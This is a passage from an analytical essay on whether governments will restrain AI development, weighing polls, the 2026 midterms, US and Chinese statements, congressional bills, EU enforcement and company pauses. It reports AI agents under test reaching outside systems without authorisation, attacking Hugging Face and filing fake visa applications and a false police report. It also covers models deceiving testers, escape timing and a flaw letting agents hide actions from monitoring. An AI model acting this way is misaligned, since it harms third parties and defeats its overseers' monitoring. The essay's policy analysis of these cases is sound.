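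Her examples vary in strength. Both cost and caution have held back nuclear power, and she admits that some of the weapons on her list may not be useful. Human genetic modification is a better example, because it might make a country more competitive, yet states barely pursue it even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. China imprisoned one of its own scientists for editing the genes of babies, with no foreign inspectors involved and no need for a serious scare first.

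These cases challenge the assumption in premise 1 that nothing milder than intrusive controls can work, though they do not contradict premise 2, which concerns the intrusive controls themselves. The challenge is weaker when a single violator can cause more damage. Restraint on editing human genes survived one scientist's experiment because the experiment did little harm to anyone in other countries. If one careless project could build a superintelligence that nobody controls, informal restraint would have to hold in every capable country at once. Grace's cases are therefore better evidence that governments and companies could slow AI down than that they could stop it without inspections.

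## How frightened governments are

The first claim in Premise 3 is that states are not currently frightened enough to accept intrusive controls. Speeches are weak evidence either way, because a leader can call AI terrifying without giving anything up. A state is frightened in the relevant sense if it would give up something it values, such as economic growth, military advantage or the secrecy of its computing sites, to reduce the danger.

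This definition has a weakness, because what a government will give up for a control depends on how much it expects the control to help, as well as on how worried it is. If a control would cut the chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$, and the disaster would cause a loss of $L$, the control is worth at most $\Delta p \times L$. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent and thinks a treaty would remove all of it. Another puts the chance at 20 percent but expects rivals to cheat, so it thinks the treaty would remove only a twentieth of the risk. Both would give up at most $0.01L$ for the treaty, although the second government thinks disaster is twenty times as likely.

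A government that does little to restrain AI may not be worried about it, or may be worried but afraid of falling behind rivals. Precautions that help whatever rivals do, such as testing domestic companies' models before anyone uses them, can distinguish the two. A worried government would still want these precautions, so one that won't adopt even these is probably not very worried.

Alarm among experts, worry among the public, leaders' belief in the danger and the willingness to make sacrifices are separate, and each can rise without the next. In 2026, expert alarm and public worry rose much faster than the willingness to make sacrifices.

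### Experts and voters

Many AI researchers were uneasy before the events of 2026. In late 2023 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

The people building the systems have since become more outspoken. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies have called for stricter regulation, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But the statistician William Fithian noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should force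 it to, Common Dreams reports. If fear is measured by what someone will give up, Wang's essay is weak evidence of it.

Americans generally tell pollsters that they favour caution on AI. In spring 2025 Gallup asked roughly 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 80 percent said it should. The question is better than most because it includes a drawback, but the drawback is vague and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing.

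In November 2026, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). That total makes the opposition look more widespread than it was. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Even so, communities turned away investment and tax revenue.

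Opposition to data centres did not come mainly from fear of losing control of AI. The Talking Points Memo article reports an August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, in which 65 percent opposed data centres in their own communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago also found environmental concern, with 53 percent of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

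Voters also cared more about other issues than about AI. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Those shares are high for a topic that hardly featured in earlier elections. But according to CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. Asked to choose their most important issue from a list, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

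A ban on local data centres, whatever its motive, could still slow AI by raising the cost of computing and delaying some large training runs. But a company that cannot build in Ohio can build in Texas or abroad, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Voters who object to noise and water use have no reason to demand inspections of data centres overseas.

### What leaders would give up

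President Trump moved from dismissing the danger to conceding that AI needs some care. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Speaking by phone to an industry conference that month, he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. On 22 September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in".

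In the midterm elections six weeks later, Republicans lost more than 40 seats in the House and at least seven in the Senate, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview*. In that interview, published within a week of the vote, Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working with Democrats on them. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* adds that he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, he again refused to let anyone stifle AI but also said, "We have to be careful," according to VOA.

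The change of tone is real, but Trump has not named anything he would give up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), he said in the same interview that the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claim and that China was a year behind. Taken literally, his objection would still allow considerable restraint, since a country with a year's lead could accept a delay of several months and still be first. His doubts about the danger are the bigger obstacle, because someone who thinks $\Delta p$ is close to zero will not accept even a delay that preserves his country's lead.

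Trump said that the Justice Department had told the head of a large AI firm to "get ready to go to jail" for something bad the person was reportedly doing with AI. He would not name the person, so nobody can check the story. If the story is true, it shows that the government will threaten an executive whose conduct it dislikes, but to restrain a technology, the government would have to stop companies from doing things that are currently legal and profitable.

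Other powerful Republicans were no more willing to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in September because he thought China would overtake the United States. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

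Washington has taken a few mild precautions. In June Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily share models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. These steps show some worry. But testing domestic models is useful regardless of what China does, and the government let companies choose whether to take part.

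The Chinese government warns about AI but refuses to slow it down. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 said that AI must always remain under human control, and official safety guidance published in 2024 listed AI escaping control among future risks. Yet Beijing responded to the American companies' appeal in September by complaining of fear-mongering. It may think the danger is manageable, or it may suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

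China does have guardrails on AI, contrary to Trump's claim. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. But the rules exempt research and development that does not serve the public, so they restrict use but not development. They show that the Chinese state will burden its AI industry to control what citizens read, but not that it would impose as great a burden to prevent a loss of control over AI.

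According to VOA, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in China that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement mentioned the agreement. Neither leader gave up much, because both want to remain in command of their own armed forces and neither has offered to let the other check compliance.

### The United Nations in September

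Leaders of smaller countries spoke with more urgency. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) lists these appeals and asks for something more practical.

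Finland and Norway have no frontier developers to restrain, so they gave up little by signing the declaration. Aguirre suggests that countries go further and shut companies out of their markets if the companies cannot meet basic safety requirements. A group of 22 countries could do this without American or Chinese permission, but it would lose access to some of the best AI products and might face American retaliation. Trump has already threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). A market ban would therefore be good evidence that these governments are frightened.

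Earlier declarations are a reason for caution. Kraus follows the statements of the G7, a group of rich democracies, from 2016 to 2025. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the G7 wrote a code of conduct that covered biological threats and even self-replicating models. Its 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety", and Britain and the United States also removed the word from the names of their AI safety institutes. Official concern fell between the code of conduct and the 2025 statement, even though AI had become much more capable.

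### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have made the most restrictive proposal in Congress. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in early September 2026 and unveiled it on the 23rd. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that did. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

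The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that existing models already qualify. The bill also prohibits certain warning signs, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or modify its own functions. Present models can do some of these things to some degree, so the bill's reach would depend largely on the thresholds the new department set.

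Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for a more measured approach. Casar acknowledged that some critics object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

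In September the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The elections made a hearing more likely, since Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Sanders has asked the new majority to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called this the top priority for Congress.

The proposed ban is still unlikely to become law soon. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats before the election, so a loss of seven would give Democrats and their allies 54. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House. The sponsors would need nearly every Democrat and many Republicans, but not all Democrats want a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, called for an agreement with China on basic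 inspections and safety standards. Such a bill might attract more votes, and it would be closer to the limited controls that frontier training currently requires.

### Why worry may not become policy

Voters who dislike a danger do not necessarily reward politicians for preventing it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied this problem using presidential election results from American counties and records of disaster damage and federal spending. They compared changes in each county's vote with changes in federal spending there, which helped them separate the effect of the money from the county's usual politics. They also distinguished relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, which it funds beforehand to reduce the damage.

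Healy and Malhotra found that the president's party gained votes in counties that received more disaster relief, but that preparedness spending earned it no detectable reward. Politicians who wanted to be re-elected therefore had little reason to shift money from relief to preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness, even though they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later losses.

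Controls on AI are purely preventive. If they work, no disaster occurs, and voters see only the products they went without. If humans lost control of AI, politicians might also have no chance to make up for earlier neglect by providing relief afterward.

The comparison has limits, because most voters never hear about a grant to strengthen a levee and so can hardly reward it, whereas everyone would hear about a national pause on AI. In 2026, politicians also won votes by opposing data centres before any catastrophe. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both made the issue central to winning campaigns, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But their supporters mostly objected to costs they could already see, such as higher electricity bills. Healy and Malhotra's result would predict less enthusiasm for a candidate who promised to prevent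 something that had never happened.

Companies also spend money to influence the rules. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times its 2023 total. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

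Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates in the midterms despite the money spent. Lobbyists may have more success with the details of a bill, which few voters follow, and with governments that hope for an AI industry of their own. France, for example, had proposed bringing general-purpose models under the European Union's AI law, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the law could kill the company. Kraus does not claim that lobbying alone explains the reversal, but Trump's election cannot explain it, because France had changed its position a year earlier.

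Governments that depend on AI for economic growth have a reason to hesitate to restrain it, even when nobody lobbies them. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That overstates what the economy would lose without AI, since some of the money would have gone elsewhere and much of the equipment is imported. But a president who stopped the investment would immediately get the blame for the slowdown.

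On 5 November, after the midterms, the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, its biggest drop since April 2025. The Bulgarian news site Vesti connects the fall with fears that Democrats would tighten AI regulation. Trump said the election cost the stock market $3 trillion, but he blamed the Democrats' ideology in general, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*. Many Americans keep their retirement savings in shares, so a government that seriously considered an AI pause could expect complaints from them before it passed any law.

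### The case that regulation will come by default

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, predicted substantial regulation even if the people most worried about AI did nothing more to bring it about. Many stories of AI catastrophe assume that society will notice the danger too late or do little about it, but Barnett thought there were already clear signs that this was false.

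His argument depends on the public seeing what AI can do before it becomes uncontrollable. If AI improves in steps and spreads through the economy, people will meet powerful systems at work and in the news for years before anyone builds a superintelligence. They will see jobs change and smaller accidents happen, and they will ask politicians to respond. Governments now closely regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, which gives this argument some support. On this view, it would be surprising if AI transformed the economy while the industry stayed lightly regulated.

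Barnett's leading example was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, issued in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. He concluded that people concerned about AI should worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be thoughtful and well targeted.

Much of the first half of this forecast has held. AI became a major issue in a national election within three years. Heads of leading companies are asking for laws, possible presidential candidates are publishing plans, and California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Any prediction made in 2023 that the public would ignore the arrival of advanced AI has been wrong so far.

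Barnett's expectation about regulation has proved less accurate, at least in the United States, the country that matters most. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has done little since. Voters restricted data centres because they are large, noisy and nearby, but the training runs inside them remained mostly unregulated. His concern about the quality of regulation looks well founded, since the bill Anthropic circulated in October would rarely have let the government block a model.

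Barnett did not predict regulation by 2026, and the new Congress may yet pass something substantial, so the forecast has not failed. But the pessimistic argument is about speed. Under the time budget, governments had one year to recognise the danger and decide how to respond, yet four years after the release of ChatGPT, no federal law limited what an American company could train.

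## Whether accidents and near misses make governments act

Governments that are calm about AI today might become alarmed if something went wrong. People who expect this usually hope for a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to reveal a greater danger but small enough to leave time to respond. The second half of premise 3 is that governments will not become alarmed in time. The accidents of 2026 are a first test of that claim.

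### What makes an incident a warning

An incident must meet four conditions to serve as a warning shot. Officials and the public must see it, attribute it to AI, and take it as a sign of something worse rather than a repairable fault. It must also happen while the controls it would persuade them to adopt can still work.

If AI lending software ruined a large bank, everyone would notice, and there would probably be time to act. But investigators would also find careless managers, low reserves and panicking depositors, and the bank and its software supplier would blame each other. Even if the software got most of the blame, people would naturally conclude that banks should not rely on untested programs. Financial regulators already have the powers to act on that quickly, but their rules would not affect how anyone trains a frontier model.

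Suppose that terrorists use a model to help them make a pathogen and kill thousands of people. Once the police had shown that the model gave real help, most people would accept that AI was partly responsible and that worse misuse could follow, but they would not expect loss of control. Governments might require companies to vet customers and screen orders for genetic material, and might restrict models that anyone can download. A company could obey all these rules and still lose control of a model it used only internally. The attack might still help prevent loss of control indirectly, since a government that had started licensing AI laboratories for fear of terrorists would already have the power to stop a dangerous training run.

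A model might deceive its testers without doing harm, for example by behaving well only when it detects a test. AI is certainly the cause in such a case, and the behaviour is direct evidence that people might lose control of a stronger model. This evidence may also come years before any loss of control. But nobody outside the company sees anything happen, and a politician who reads about it may dismiss it as a curiosity.

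Widely noticed incidents usually have explanations other than loss of control, while the best evidence about loss of control tends to appear in technical reports. A capable system with the goal of escaping would also have reason to wait until it was likely to succeed. Most failed attempts would then come from weaker systems, whose attempts are the easiest to dismiss.

A large number of incidents might make up for this. Say, purely for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that people see a given incident, a 60 percent chance that they then blame AI, a 50 percent chance that they then take it as a sign of worse, and a 50 percent chance that it comes early enough. The chance that it meets all four conditions is

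$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.12.$$

With ten such incidents, the chance that at least one qualifies is

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{10} \approx 0.72.$$

This treats the incidents as independent, which they are not. If officials decided the first was an ordinary software fault, they would probably interpret the next nine the same way, and the true figure would be much lower.

### Why warnings might change little

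People who doubt that an AI accident would make governments act point to COVID-19. Some biologists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them, which is called gain-of-function research. An accident during this research could start a pandemic, whether or not one caused COVID-19. Few laboratories do this work and it makes little money, yet governments did not agree to ban it even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The doubters argue that governments therefore will not agree to halt AI, which is worth far more and which armies want.

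According to this argument, officials under pressure choose measures that are ready, popular and demand little of powerful groups, even if those measures don't address the cause. After an AI disaster, they might fund better cyber defences or require labels on AI-generated videos.

The response to COVID-19 is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. COVID-19 made the danger of pandemics unmistakable, but nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory, so governments cannot clearly attribute the harm to laboratory research. President Trump did eventually suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, although this came more than five years after the pandemic began and did not bind other countries. Pessimists can fairly reply that people will also dispute the cause of an AI disaster, especially if companies with a lot of money at stake do so.

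Governments might also understand a warning and respond by speeding up development. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and in 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German atomic bomb. The American government eventually took the warning seriously and built the bomb itself.

### Why a crisis might still be the only opening

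Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are just as pessimistic about ordinary diplomacy, but more hopeful about crises. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. In their view, better summits will not change either position, but a crisis might, because it forces quick decisions, weakens those who would normally block them, and makes the harm of doing nothing obvious.

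Governments' chance to act after an accident or near miss soon passes, as attention moves on and the usual interests regain their influence. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that what governments achieve before then depends on whether people see the event as a shared crisis or an isolated failure, whether someone has the recognised authority to act, whether channels for coordination already exist, and whether the main powers' incentives align.

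Most of the paper's recommendations are therefore about preparing before a crisis. It says governments should have treaty texts ready, made of separate parts that they can adopt quickly, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They should give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and decide in advance what would trigger them. Engineers should prepare ways to shut a model down or distribute a fix. Officials should plan how to explain a crisis without causing panic or blaming the wrong thing. The paper also calls for back channels between rival governments and their experts, and for companies to share more of what they know about failures.

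These preparations respond well to the pessimists' main point, because if frightened officials pick whatever is ready, it makes sense to have something better ready. They would also be fairly cheap. Britain gave its institute £100 million over its first two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major AI companies spend in a week.

Preparation cannot supply the fourth condition, though, because drafting a treaty in advance does not make Washington and Beijing want the same thing. Relying on a crisis to prompt action also poses a danger with AI that it does not with banks or reactors, because if the crisis is itself a loss of control, it may come too late for governments to respond.

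### The incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly reached outside systems without authorisation, most notably in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face. In October the European commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, attributed such incidents to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that some of Anthropic's agents filed fictitious visa applications with the State Department and a false report of a killing with the Philadelphia police.

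These incidents clearly met the first two conditions. They were in the news for months, and the companies themselves said their AI was responsible. They also came early enough for at least some controls, if the forecasts of superintelligence within a year or so are wrong. The key question is whether governments took them as a sign of worse to come, and the best evidence is what governments did next.

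| Date | Response | Does it bind anyone? | Does it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or 29 August 2026 | EU's first requests for information | Partly; companies risk fines for misleading answers | No |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No |
| 29 September | White House Accord | No | No |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission inquiry confirmed | Only through existing consumer law | No |
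| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | No; it advises the president | No |
| 6 November | EU's questions about the incidents | Partly, as in August | No |
| January 2026 to 2028 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, developers of frontier models | Hardly; they require disclosure and audits |
| Early December 2026 | Three bills in Congress | Not yet law | One could, if it passed |

### The White House

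The one-page White House Accord is 308 words long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes what six companies agreed to do, including monitoring their models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, setting up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and having outsiders audit it. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called them "no substitute for hard law", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

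The Accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outside audits might catch careless security, and two months is fast for any government programme. But the companies hire their own auditors, and nothing obliges a company to stop work if its auditor finds serious problems.

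Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days after the Accord and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It has 120 days to report, until early February 2027. Its charter includes improving responses to AI incidents under existing legal powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton had rejected a pause before he took the job. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in an interview on 30 September he compared AI with aviation, where the government had promoted the industry and safety together.

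Clayton took a firmer line because of the visa applications. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said on 17 October, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also said the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. The Force went further in a statement, saying that notifying victims and repairing the harm was "not optional", but RMF24 notes that the statement named no penalties.

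Clayton's words show that the administration sees the incidents as cases in which a company sold or tested a faulty product. On this view, the company should admit the fault, fix it and compensate anyone it harmed. That is a reasonable way to treat a faulty product, but it gives no reason to slow the development of the next model. Slowing down would make sense only if the fault were likely to become more dangerous and harder to fix.

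The government also has less formal powers. The June order on voluntary testing, which came before the attack on Hugging Face, gives officials up to 30 days to review a new model but no power to block its launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By July, however, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approved releases, according to a CNBC report reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that officials had finished the testing rules in August but had not published them. The rules were still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open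 Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Companies may find it hard to refuse such requests, even when they are called voluntary. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the administration imposed export controls on a leading AI company earlier in 2026, with little explanation. Emil Michael, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not cooperate. But this pressure has mainly affected who may use a finished model. No statute governs it, so a president could drop it overnight or use it against a company for political reasons.

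The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can at least rely on the consumer protection law it enforces. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating the industry, and the Cato Institute cites reports that it is examining OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack may not have prompted it.

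### Washington and Beijing

The agreement with China came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their official texts side by side. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

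Neither government has said in detail what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had said that each country should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

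The AI channel took less than three months, compared with five for the convention that followed Chernobyl, but unlike the convention it created no legal duty to report accidents. Wilkinson and colleagues still recommend it as one of several back channels, and it could matter a great deal if one country's AI agents attacked the other and the victim had to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate.

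The American government does not want its talks with China to lead to controls on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The incidents have made the two countries somewhat more willing to talk about accidents, but the American government has ruled out the kind of agreement premise 1 calls for.

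### Europe and the American states

The European Union had a law in force when the incidents happened. On 2 August its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The requests covered model security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release.

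The two accounts also leave some doubt about whether these requests are legally binding. Mondaq says they are, and that companies risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", and for some other AI systems the law lets companies decline to answer a simple request. If the AI Office finds the answers insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself.

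On 6 November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again, this time about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had filed reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Mandatory reporting, the measure Clayton is considering, is evidently not enough on its own.

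Lawyers also disagree about whether Europe's law covers these incidents. Some argue that it does not, because it applies only to models already on the market and the agents were still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the European market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Even if courts accept this, the law would apply only after a model had escaped from its test, which is later than people worried about loss of control would want.

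American states also have binding laws, though these mostly require disclosure. California's law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It has applied since January 2026, so it is not a response to the incidents. According to Tam's *United States*, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for stronger legislation on 18 November, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

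### The bills before Congress

Congress has gone furthest towards treating the incidents as a warning of worse to come, though only in plans and proposed laws. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and advise colleagues on how to respond. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

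The draft SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to include the power to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would fully qualify as a control on development, and the incidents helped make it a serious proposal within months.

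Most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, those parts would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, which is the kind of preparation Wilkinson and colleagues want.

The Act has only one Republican sponsor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January. They would therefore need four Republicans to get past a filibuster and many more to override a veto.

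Another case that autumn suggests that slow procedure is not the main obstacle. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued its binding rule on Chinese customers' use of American chips in data centres abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on an export restriction list. Lau and colleagues describe bipartisan support for going further. The scandal may not have caused the rule, since officials may already have been preparing it. Still, the government used binding powers to restrict a rival's access to AI in the same weeks that it was asking American companies to set their own deadlines.

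### The pauses companies imposed on themselves

The only measures that stopped any frontier training came from the companies. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, the company blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

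Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model is almost four times as long as OpenAI's pause. The two are hard to compare by length alone, because Anthropic is postponing new work, while OpenAI interrupted work already under way. OpenAI stopped to fix a problem and resumed when it judged the problem fixed, and its pause did not give outside researchers or governments time to catch up.

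Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it was safe to resume training. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

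These pauses show that stopping is technically easy and that a leading company can do it for a week or two without serious harm. They are poor evidence that companies would stop for a year, because the harm from falling behind a competitor grows every week.

### What a larger shock might change

Governments paid attention to the incidents of 2026. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, there was a White House agreement, a new task force, and a channel between the two leading AI powers. The extreme version of premise 3, that no accident can get a government's attention, is therefore false.

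The incidents did not slow AI development. The quick measures were voluntary or dealt with reporting, and the binding ones mostly rested on existing laws. Wilkinson and colleagues find that responses to a crisis work best when they draw on existing institutions, but there are few AI institutions with binding powers. If the cause of the incidents was the pace of development and not poor security at a few companies, the response also fits the pessimists' prediction that measures would miss the cause.

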